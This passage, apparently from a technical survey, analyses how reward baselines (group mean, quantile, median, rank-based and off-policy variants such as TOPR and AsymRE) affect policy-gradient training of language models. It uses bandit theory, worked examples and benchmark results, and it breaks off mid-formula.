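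Their explanation uses the committal rate. Suppose that the policy samples the same action $a$ at every step, and measure how fast the probability of all other actions, $1-\pi_t(a)$, shrinks. The committal rate is the largest power of $t$ at which it does so:

$$\kappa=\sup\Big\{\alpha\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\alpha}\big(1-\pi_t(a)\big)<\infty\Big\}.$$

A rate of 1 is the borderline. If the other actions have a total probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the chance of sampling none of them in the first $n$ steps is

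$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which goes to zero, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. If their probability is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the corresponding product approaches 1/2, and half of all runs never try anything else.

With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, because each repetition of an action adds at least a constant amount to its logit and the other actions' probabilities shrink exponentially. The value baseline lowers the rate to 1. When one action dominates, the policy's expected reward is close to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero and further repetitions change the policy little. In the example with probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%, the value baseline is 0.68, and the second-best action has an advantage of 0.02 instead of the 0.695 it had with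 the lower baseline. Once the best action is more than 7/3 times as likely as the worst, the value baseline exceeds 0.7 and the second-best action loses probability whenever the policy samples it.

This guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. Mei and colleagues simulated a problem with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, in which the policy initially chose the second-best action 88% of the time. It stayed near that action for about eight million steps before finding the best one. The theory also assumes access to the exact expected reward, and with noisy rewards the step size must depend on quantities that are unknown in practice.

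### Ordinary gradients

Most of these failures depend on the natural gradient. With the ordinary gradient, sampling action $a$ changes its logit by $\eta(R_a-b)(1-\pi(a))$. The factor $1-\pi(a)$ shrinks as the action becomes more likely, so the policy concentrates on one action more slowly, even without a good baseline. In *Small steps no more*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024) proved that the ordinary gradient without any baseline converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, if no two actions have the same expected reward.

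Runs of practical length can still get stuck. *Small steps no more* tested a problem with four actions for a million steps, with ten runs at each step size. All runs succeeded at step sizes of 1 and 10, but one run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best action. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proved a bound on the total reward lost during training, but only for very small step sizes. For example, if the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0 and training lasts a million steps, the bound requires a step size of about 0.00005. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), which treats training as a continuous process, showed that some of this restriction is necessary. If the step size is too large relative to the square of the gap between the best two actions, the total lost reward can keep growing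 in proportion to the length of training. This happens in an example that again has a close second-best action and much worse alternatives.

The choice of baseline still affected learning speed when Chung and colleagues used ordinary gradients. With a uniform initial policy and a step size of 0.5, some runs with the lower baseline did not reach the best action in the time allowed, while all runs with the other baselines did. When the initial policy heavily favoured the two inferior actions, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best action in time.

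A higher baseline does not always lead to more reward. Chung and colleagues also trained policies to move through a grid of four rooms, with small rewards in the two nearest rooms and a larger one in the farthest. With natural gradients, lower baselines often left the policy stuck, and the lowest produced a policy that reached no reward. With ordinary gradients, high and low baselines differed little at first. When the researchers scaled the changes to the baseline to match the size of the advantages, higher baselines kept the policy more varied but earned less reward.

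### From bandits to language models

These experiments mostly use one sample per update, whereas a group-mean baseline compares several. Unless all rewards in a group are equal, some responses score above the mean and some below, so the update never reinforces every response in the group. With fixed rewards, a policy that kept producing the same response would get only groups with zero reward variance. These groups would not make it more committed to that response, so its committal rate would be zero.

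The policy that gives the best response a probability of 5%, the second-best 90% and the worst 5% can also be trained with groups of eight. In 43% of groups, every response is the second-best one, so all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. Another 23% contain only second-best and worst responses, and updates from these groups reinforce the second-best. The remaining 34% contain the best response. If it appears once alongside seven second-best ones, the mean reward is 0.7375, so the best response gets an advantage of +0.26 and each of the others gets −0.04. On average, the group mean gives the same update as the value baseline, scaled by (G−1)/G, as *VSPO* (2026) also shows for bandits.

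With 0/1 rewards, the mean of a group with both correct and wrong responses is between 0 and 1, so it separates the two just as a gap baseline separates the best action from the rest. A batch mean does this too if the batch contains both outcomes. With graded rewards, however, a batch mean can be below the reward of every response to an easy prompt and above the reward of every response to a hard one. Methods that sample one response per prompt and use a batch mean, such as plain REINFORCE++, may then be committal on easy prompts and non-committal on hard ones.

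Language-model training also differs in its optimizer. It normally uses AdamW rather than natural gradients, and AdamW does not follow the ordinary gradient exactly. It rescales gradients, which could partly undo the shrinking steps that protect ordinary gradient updates from getting stuck permanently. *Small steps no more* notes that updates using the gradient divided by its length can also get stuck permanently in bandits. Nobody seems to have proved a corresponding result for AdamW with group baselines.

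A prompt also usually has many correct responses, and a policy can concentrate on a few of them. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups the policy concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones include most of the correct actions. Medium-sized groups often produce updates that reinforce common correct actions while rarer ones are absent from the group.

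Their formula gives the probability that this happens. Suppose half of all responses to a prompt are correct, and one response in 20 uses a rare but correct method. The chance that a group has mixed rewards but no response using the rare method is 45% for groups of two, 71% for four, 66% for eight and 19% for 32.

In tests with language models, increasing the group size from two to eight responses improved single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. When Plyusov and colleagues reduced the advantages in groups with many correct responses, the share of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved within 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, averaged over several mathematics benchmarks. This supports the idea that policies can converge too early on familiar solutions, though the change also gives hard prompts more relative weight.

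The closest language-model equivalent of the original comparison is between training on only correct responses and training on only wrong ones. With 0/1 rewards, a baseline of 0 gives wrong responses an advantage of zero, and a baseline of 1 does the same for correct ones. Apart from scaling and clipping, the two methods therefore have the same expected update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) introduced this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that entropy fell quickly when training on only correct responses and stayed higher when training on only wrong ones, as the bandit results would suggest. It also found that either method alone harmed reasoning. *EAPO* (2026) found the same difference in entropy on open-ended questions.

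Which of the two works better depends on how capable the model already is. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that both could work when the model was already strong in the subject, but training on correct responses was consistently better on logic tasks where the model was weak. One likely reason is that discouraging a weak model's wrong answers mostly makes other wrong answers more likely, as happens in groups where every response is wrong.

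## Dividing at a quantile instead of the mean

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (QAE; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards. As a result, QAE trains only on correct responses to prompts that the policy often fails, reinforcing them, and only on wrong responses to prompts that it mostly solves, discouraging them.

The K-quantile $b_K$ is the smallest reward in the group for which at least a share K of the group's rewards are no higher. The advantage is

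$$A_i=\frac{R_i-b_K}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO. Suppose a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1 and a share $\hat p$ of the group is correct. A share $1-\hat p$ of the rewards then equals 0. If that share is at least K, the quantile is 0, and otherwise it is 1:

$$b_K=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat p\le 1-K,\\ 1 & \text{if } \hat p>1-K.\end{cases}$$

For groups of eight and K = 0.4, Wu and colleagues' default, the switch happens between four and five correct responses.

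| Correct responses | GRPO (correct, wrong) | QAE (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +3.02, 0 |
| 4 | +1, −1 | +2, 0 |
| 5 | +0.77, −1.29 | 0, −2.07 |
| 6 | +0.58, −1.73 | 0, −2.31 |

In every row, the two advantages differ by 1/σ under both methods, and only the zero point changes. With one correct response, GRPO's seven small negative advantages add up to the same magnitude as its one large positive advantage, and QAE sets all seven to zero.

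### Effect on the average update

The quantile depends on the response's own reward, so it violates the independence condition for baselines. With groups of eight and K = 0.4, the response's reward changes the baseline only when exactly four of the other seven responses are correct. If the response is also correct, the group has five correct responses and the baseline is 1. If it is wrong, the group has four and the baseline is 0. The advantage is zero in both cases, so the response has no effect on the policy.

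At a success rate of 50%, exactly four of the other seven responses are correct 27% of the time. Without the division by σ, the average update would therefore be 73% of the true gradient. It would be 99.7% at a success rate of 10% and 97.7% at 90%. With 0/1 rewards, QAE's bias only weakens updates on prompts near the switch and does not change their direction. Taking the quantile from the other seven responses would remove the bias.

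Dividing by σ also changes how much weight each prompt gets. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient of a prompt's success rate, averaged over groups of eight responses.

| Success rate | GRPO | QAE, K = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 2.57 |

On average, QAE resembles GRPO with somewhat more weight on very hard and very easy prompts. It doesn't necessarily reduce noise, because its baseline on a hard prompt is 0, which is the same as having no baseline.

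### The entropy argument

Wu and colleagues justify the quantile by its effect on entropy. Training with a checker often makes entropy collapse, so that the policy settles on a few solutions early. DAPO counters this with "Clip-Higher", which raises the upper limit on the importance ratio so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Clip-Higher, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and volatile after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. Most of the rise came from responses with negative advantages. They concluded that using the group mean as the baseline penalizes too many responses.

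Their theoretical argument treats a whole response as a single action and gives the policy one logit per response. For a small step of size η, they approximate the change in entropy by

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\ \pi(y)\,(R(y)-b)\big),$$

which they adapt from earlier work by Cui and colleagues. Since $\log\pi$ and $\pi$ rise together, a higher baseline $b$ always gives a higher $\Delta H$. Among baselines from 0 to 1, a baseline of 0 therefore adds the least entropy on hard prompts, and a baseline of 1 preserves the most on easy ones. Wu and colleagues call this "two-sided entropy safety". It ranks baselines against one another but does not keep entropy within any fixed range.

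The ranking does not survive a check of the formula. The formula assumes that the logit of response $y$ changes on average by $\eta\,\pi(y)(R(y)-b)$. But reinforcing one response also lowers the logits of the others, and including this effect gives an average change of

$$\eta\,\pi(y)\big(R(y)-\mathbb{E}[R]\big).$$

The baseline cancels, as it does in the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The formula for $\Delta H$ holds only if $b$ is the expected reward.

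Suppose a policy gives a correct response a probability of 70% and two wrong ones 20% and 10%. The formula predicts an entropy change of −0.22η with a baseline of 0 and −0.05η with a baseline of 1, but computing the update for each possible sample and averaging gives −0.10η in both cases. In the natural-gradient version, which appears in *No Free Lunch* (2025), the entropy change is $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi, A)$. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change this covariance.

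Formulas of this kind also predict entropy poorly in real training. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared the estimate by Cui and colleagues with measured entropy changes in three Qwen models and found correlations between 0.00 and 0.05. Their own token-level estimate reached about 0.4. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found generally small correlations and noted that the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas training normally uses AdamW. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its own similar result holds for simple softmax policies and becomes much more complicated for transformers.

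The baseline can still affect entropy in ways that a first-order average misses. A low baseline makes the policy commit more to whatever it has sampled. Clipping also limits positive and negative advantages differently once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the data. This second effect probably occurred here, because clipping does nothing on fresh data, yet raising its upper limit from 0.20 to 0.26 increased the DAPO run's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.3% to 40.6%. QAE's entropy control may therefore come from how the baseline interacts with clipping, which the theory leaves out.

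### Results on Qwen3 models

Wu and colleagues trained on DAPO's set of 17,000 mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards and changed only the baseline in four existing recipes. These were Clip-Higher; Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain the tokens most responsible for entropy loss; and GSPO, which computes importance ratios for whole responses. The first three used Qwen3-8B-Base, and GSPO used the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The evaluation sampled 32 answers per problem. Each cell gives the percentage with the mean baseline, then with the quantile baseline.

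| Recipe | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | 39.7 → 48.2 | 71.2 → 71.6 | 32.7 → 34.9 | 56.7 → 57.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 42.4 → 46.0 | 68.6 → 73.2 | 33.0 → 37.4 | 52.3 → 56.3 |
| KL-Cov | 44.9 → 44.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 33.3 → 33.4 | 45.9 → 51.6 |
| GSPO | 43.8 → 47.5 | 67.9 → 71.7 | 31.2 → 32.5 | 46.6 → 48.0 |

On AMC 2023, an easier contest, the change in pass@1 ranged from −0.6 to +2.8 points. The gains are fairly consistent, but the scores have no error bars and the AIME tests are small. The largest pass@1 gain, 8.5 points with Clip-Higher, came with almost no change in pass@16, so the policy mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. With KL-Cov, pass@1 stayed the same while pass@16 rose by 4 to 6 points. Exploration alone would not obviously produce both results.

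About 80% of responses had zero advantage throughout training. Wu and colleagues present this as a sign that most responses are redundant, but it is partly a result of the rule, because QAE always gives zero advantage to one of the two outcomes, usually the more common one. Their recipe discards unanimous groups, so the figure suggests that the remaining groups were mostly lopsided. The policy still has to generate the zero-advantage responses, so skipping them saves computation only on the gradient step.

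One ablation indicates where QAE's benefit comes from. The researchers tested two variants, each of which ignores only one kind of response and gives the others advantages of QAE's size, 1/σ. The first ignores wrong responses to hard prompts (those with a success rate of up to 60%) but still rewards correct responses to easy prompts. The second ignores correct responses to easy prompts but still penalizes wrong responses to hard ones. With the usual upper clipping limit of 0.28, the first variant nearly matched full QAE and beat the second. With a stricter limit of 0.20, the second worked better. This reversal again suggests that QAE and clipping interact.

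At K = 0.8, entropy and response length grew and accuracy levelled off early, while at K = 0.2 training was stable but brought less improvement. Wu and colleagues advise using K = 0.4 if entropy is high in a run with the ordinary baseline and 0.6 if it is low, so choosing K may require doing that run first.

### Outliers in the rewards

Wu and colleagues also criticize the group mean as sensitive to outliers, since a few high rewards can raise it above the reward of a competent response. This cannot happen with 0/1 rewards, because the mean of a group containing both correct and wrong responses always lies between 0 and 1. All of their experiments used 0/1 rewards, so resistance to outliers cannot explain the gains.

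A reward model can produce outliers. If it gives four responses scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9, the mean is about 3.1, so the update discourages the first three.

| Score | Minus the mean | Minus the 0.4-quantile | Rank reward minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.50 |
| 1.1 | −2.0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 1.2 | −1.9 | +0.1 | +0.17 |
| 9 | +5.9 | +7.9 | +0.50 |

Whether the group mean is a good baseline here depends on how often the policy earns a 9. If it does so in a quarter of its responses, its average reward is about 3.1 and the other responses are below average. If it does so in one response out of a hundred, its average is about 1.2, and this group's mean is far too high. Updates based on the mean still go in the right direction on average over many groups, but individual updates are noisy.

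The quantile protects the ordinary responses, but it also raises the outlier's advantage from 5.9 to 7.9. If the outlier's reward of 9 is a mistake by the reward model, or the result of reward hacking, the policy now learns that response faster.

Ranks limit the outlier itself. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, argue that the unbounded scores of reward models make group means unstable, and they replace each score with

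$$\frac{r_{\max}-r}{r_{\max}-1},$$

where $r$ is the response's rank, 1 is the best rank and $r_{\max}$ the worst. The best of four responses then gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0, whatever the scores were. On open-ended writing tasks, converting the scores of two existing reward models into ranks improved on GRPO with the raw scores in most domains. The conversion has the same weakness as dividing by the group's standard deviation, only more so, because a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 7.8. It suits reward models whose ordering is more trustworthy than their distances.

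For mathematics, Niu and colleagues add a small bonus for rank to the checker's reward. This provides a signal even when all responses are correct, but it can give a correct response a negative advantage only because the others were better, so they limit the penalty on correct responses. This hybrid did somewhat better on reasoning tasks than using ranks alone.

### Median baselines

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) uses the median as a robust baseline for small groups, where one unusual reward shifts the mean most. The method samples one extra response so that the group has an odd number of responses. It then subtracts the median reward from each reward and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. Finally, it leaves out the median response, because its advantage is zero.

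Kim ran training on five combinations of model and mathematics dataset. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen3-1.7B. It includes a control that draws the extra response and drops the response with the smallest advantage, but still uses the mean and standard deviation.

| Responses used in the update | GRPO | Extra response, mean | Extra response, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
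| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

The extra response alone does not explain the improvement, but the control does not isolate the effect of the median because the divisor changes too. The paper lists three sampled responses for the 83.5% run in one place and four in another, so the comparison in the first row may be uneven.

Kim attributes the gains to fewer "sign flips", meaning advantages whose sign differs from the one that a reference group of 128 responses would give. Kim supports this with an experiment in which the signs of randomly chosen advantages were reversed, and accuracy fell as more were reversed. The experiment overstates the harm from a noisy mean, because a random reversal can hit a response with a large advantage, whereas an error in the baseline changes the sign only for responses whose rewards are close to the baseline.

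The explanation fits GSM8K better than MATH. The GSM8K reward is 2 for an exact match, 1.5 for a numerically equal answer in another form and 0 otherwise, so the middle value can fall on either side of the mean. The MATH reward is either 2 or 0, so there is no middle value. The sign flips that Kim measured on MATH probably come from groups in which all responses get the same reward, which makes every advantage zero.

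With only two possible rewards, the median of an odd group is the majority's reward, so the method becomes QAE with K = 0.5. Every majority response gets an advantage of zero, not just one. More than half of the rewards equal the median, so the MAD is also zero, and the published formula divides the minority's advantages by only the small constant that prevents division by zero. If that constant were 0.0001, a single correct response among three would get an advantage of 20,000. Yet Kim reports gains of 2.2 to 4.6 points on MATH with groups of two and four. Either the optimizer and gradient-norm clipping compensate for the large scale, or the code differs from the formula.

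Dividing by the MAD also exaggerates the advantages of real outliers. For scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9, the median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.1, so the last response gets an advantage of 78. With GRPO's mean and standard deviation, it would get 2. Kim acknowledges that the method has not been tested with learned reward models, where outliers matter most.

### Only correct or only wrong responses

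At extreme values of K, QAE trains on only one kind of response. With groups of eight, a K of 1/8 or less reinforces only correct responses in every mixed group, and a K above 7/8 discourages only wrong ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* compares these extremes using a baseline that is the same for every prompt. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset with eight responses each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

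| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Only correct responses | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Only wrong responses | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on only wrong responses almost matched GRPO at one attempt and kept the starting model's range of solutions, while training on only correct responses lost some of that range. The last row gives correct responses an advantage of +0.1 and wrong ones −1, which is equivalent to using 0/1 rewards with a fixed baseline of 0.91 and scaling the advantages up by 10%.

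The paper attributes the difference to what happens to tokens the policy did not sample. Rewarding a token takes probability away from all alternatives, including other correct ones, while penalizing a token passes its probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are. Discouraging errors therefore works well if the model's next-best guesses are good. Results with Qwen3-4B fit this explanation. With its "thinking" mode off, the model reached 94.0% on MATH after training on only wrong responses, close to the 94.5% it already achieved with the mode on. Training on only correct responses brought no improvement.

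Even in this favourable setting, performance declined after several hundred updates on only wrong responses, though not when correct ones kept a small weight. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* then repeated the comparison on three models and got different results for each. With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training on either kind of response alone raised the training reward, though less than training on both. With a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone damaged its reasoning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on only correct responses taught the policy to guess answers without working them out. Training it on only wrong ones eventually produced garbled text, evidently because pushing probability away from likely tokens for long enough raises the probability of irrelevant ones.

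The same paper also varied the balance on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Halving the advantages of correct responses relative to those of wrong ones gave the best validation results. This reduction is much milder than the factor of 0.1 in the earlier experiment. Both ratios are fixed, whereas QAE changes the balance with the difficulty of the prompt.

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, vary the balance by difficulty more gradually. For a group with a share $\hat p$ of correct responses, their advantages are

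$$A_{\text{correct}}=\Big(\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}\Big)^{\beta_+},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\Big(\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\Big)^{\beta_-}.$$

Setting both exponents to 0 gives advantages of +1 and −1 for every prompt, and setting both to 0.5 gives GRPO. Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B started from 0 and raised one exponent at a time. Raising either exponent to 0.5 improved accuracy, but raising $\beta_+$ increased entropy while raising $\beta_-$ lowered it. An entropy bonus also increased entropy but helped accuracy less than raising $\beta_+$ did. These results count against treating a particular level of entropy as the goal, a tendency in the argument for QAE.

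Gu and colleagues also found that penalties on hard prompts can become too weak. When one response in eight is correct, each wrong response gets an advantage of −0.38 with a $\beta_-$ of 0.5 and −0.23 with a $\beta_-$ of 0.75. The benefit disappeared at 0.75, which they attribute to the policy no longer unlearning common errors. QAE sets the same penalty to zero and still improved on its starting recipes. It also gives the correct response an advantage of 3.02, compared with 1 in the runs that varied only $\beta_-$, so a strong enough reward for rare successes may make up for the missing penalties.

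## Responses that did not come from the current model

A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only when the policy samples its own responses, because then pushes of equal strength cancel on average. If an older policy μ produced the responses and the program applies no importance ratios, a baseline $b$ adds

$$-b\sum_y \mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

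to the expected update. The KL divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from μ. Its gradient is zero when the two policies are the same, which recovers the on-policy result. Otherwise a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the old one and a negative baseline pulls it back, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. The baseline has become part of what training optimises.

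In the earlier example, an old policy chose response A (reward 11) a quarter of the time and response B (reward 10) the rest of the time, while the current policy chooses each half the time. The table shows the expected update without importance ratios, and the policy that results if the program keeps training on the old policy's data.

| Baseline | Expected update to A's logit | Eventual probability of A |
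|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.38 | 27% |
| 9 | −0.13 | 40% |
| 10 | +0.13 | 100% |
| 10.25 (mean reward of the old data) | +0.19 | 100% |

With a baseline of 0, training mostly imitates the old data and favors the better response only very slightly. Full importance ratios would give the true gradient, 0.25, in every row. If the ratios are capped, the baseline affects the gradient again, but Le Roux and colleagues show that it does so only through responses whose ratio exceeds the cap. A negative baseline discourages further increases in those ratios, while a positive one encourages them.

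### Responses missing from the data

The old data contain only a tiny fraction of what a language model could write, so it matters what happens to everything else. For a policy with one logit per response, the expected change in the logit of response $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,\big(R(y)-b\big)-\pi(y)\,\big(\bar R_\mu-b\big),$$

where $\bar R_\mu$ is the mean reward of the old data. If the old policy never produced $y$, only the second term remains. A baseline below the data's mean reward lowers the logits of all such responses, and a baseline above it raises them, most of all for the responses that are already likely. The mean itself leaves them alone.

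A high baseline is risky on old data. Training keeps lowering the probability of wrong answers that the policy already rarely produces, and that probability can move to text that nobody has scored. This can continue indefinitely because the log-probability of a response has no lower bound. On-policy training limits the effect, since a response that becomes rare also stops appearing in the samples.

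### Tapering the wrong responses

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux and colleagues, restores this brake for wrong responses only. With rewards of +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, it multiplies the log-probability gradient of each response by

$$+1\ \text{(correct)},\qquad -\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big)\ \text{(wrong)}.$$

A wrong response that has become a hundredth as likely as it was under the old policy has a weight of 0.01, but a correct response keeps its full weight even if the current policy almost never produces it. Ordinary importance ratios would shrink that weight too, so the policy would be slow to make a good answer likely again. Le Roux and colleagues proved that the objective has an upper limit if the weight of wrong responses can fall to zero, and that any positive minimum weight removes the limit.

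A baseline $c$ between −1 and 1 changes the two rewards to $1-c$ and $-(1+c)$. If a share $p$ of the dataset is correct, the correct and the wrong responses carry these total weights before any tapering:

$$W_+=p(1-c),\qquad W_-=(1-p)(1+c).$$

The effective share of correct responses is $W_+/(W_++W_-)$. The two weights add up to $1+(1-2p)c$, the denominator in the paper's formula, so the two expressions agree. With 20% correct responses, the effective share depends on the baseline as follows.

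| Baseline c | Weight of a correct response | Weight of a wrong response | Effective share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 43% |
| −0.6 (mean reward) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

A baseline equal to the mean reward, $2p-1$, gives an effective share of 50% on any dataset. A baseline of −1 discards the wrong responses and leaves plain imitation of the correct ones.

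To find the best effective share of correct solutions, Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two sets of 50,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, one 10% correct and one 50% correct, and varied the baseline. With both sets, accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10% to 20% and fell markedly above 50%. The peak was in the same range on MATH. For the set with 50% correct solutions, an effective share in that range requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the mean reward of 0. Mixing the data to the desired share worked slightly better than reaching it through the baseline.

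Tapering probably explains why such high baselines are safe here. With 20% correct responses and a baseline of 0, the wrong responses initially outweigh the correct ones by four to one, so unseen responses gain probability. But the total weight of the wrong responses cannot exceed their current total probability. When that probability drops below 20%, the correct responses outweigh the wrong ones and unseen responses start to lose probability.

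The main experiments used no baseline, and a checker graded solutions by their final answers. The starting model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and each method then made one pass over this fixed dataset without a KL penalty. REINFORCE without ratios improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions no longer contained a readable final answer. PPO stopped improving early because its clipping removes the gradient from responses whose probability has changed too much. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training only on the correct solutions was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than TOPR. On MATH, where each problem had 32 solutions, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's single-attempt accuracy.

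Capping the ratios for both correct and wrong responses reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR, but it failed to recover when correct responses had a very small effective share. Uncapped ratios matched TOPR in the standard setting, where about a third of the solutions were wrong. When 60% were wrong and the limit on gradient size was much looser, uncapped ratios left the model worse than it started, while TOPR still improved it.

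Le Roux and colleagues also used the finding about shares to choose data over several rounds of sampling and training. For each problem, they sampled 64 solutions, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for random selection. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce and discarding any of them was harmful.

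### Setting the baseline below the mean

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend lowering the baseline for off-policy training. Their method, AsymRE, subtracts a tunable baseline $V$ from the reward and uses no importance ratios. They proved that the policy improves when $V$ is below the expected reward. In bandit problems and language-model reasoning tasks, they found that off-policy training benefits from emphasising high rewards over penalising low ones.

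The two recommendations are consistent because only TOPR tapers the wrong responses. Their contribution to its update shrinks as the policy makes them less likely, so they can safely dominate at the start. AsymRE has no such tapering and instead relies on a baseline below the mean to keep unseen responses from gaining probability. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the same adjustment as regularisation. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every advantage, which is equivalent to adding a term that imitates all the old policy's responses, good and bad.

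This safety comes with slower progress away from the old policy, as the first table shows for a baseline of 9. In an independent test, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO in off-policy training on mathematics, with mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 and 5.4 higher on GSM8K, but 4.5 lower on AMC 2023 and 4.3 lower on AIME 2025. The baseline is not the only difference between the methods, because GRPO normally also clips its ratios and divides by the group's spread.

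Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked when an off-policy update at least leaves the best policy unchanged. For a broad class of updates, they proved that this requires either whole-response importance ratios or a KL penalty combined with one particular baseline. The penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from each response's reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. At the optimum, this penalised reward is the same for every response.

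For example, suppose β = 1 and two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and equal probability under the reference policy. The best policy gives the first a probability of 73.1%. The penalised reward is then 1 − log(0.731/0.5) = 0.62 for the first response and 0 − log(0.269/0.5) = 0.62 for the second. The group mean is 0.62 whichever policy sampled the responses, so every advantage is zero and training stays at the optimum. With a baseline of 0.5, every response would have an advantage of 0.12, and training would move the model toward the responses the old policy produced.

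That drift can still be useful. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the group mean requires data that cover the responses of every policy under consideration, which old data rarely do. With a lowered baseline, they proved a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match. They interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, the standard remedy in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, because it keeps the policy away from responses that the data barely cover. These theoretical bounds do not determine how far to lower the baseline in a particular run.

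### The policy gradient as a covariance

Much off-policy data is only slightly off. A system may cap the importance ratios, or its generation software may assign marginally different probabilities from its training software. Han and Hu analyse this situation by writing the policy gradient as a covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. On-policy, the average log-probability gradient is zero, so

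$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\nabla\log\pi\big).$$

With capped ratios, the average of the weighted log-probability gradients is no longer zero, so the expected product of the reward and the weighted gradient differs from their covariance. Adding a constant to all rewards should make no difference, but it changes the expected product and leaves the covariance the same. In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, a cap of 1.5 and no baseline gave an expected update of −0.44 to A's logit. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the update to −6.69, while the covariance stays at 0.20.

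The group mean makes the program estimate the covariance. If $s_i$ is the log-probability gradient of response $i$ multiplied by its capped ratio, then

$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,s_i$$

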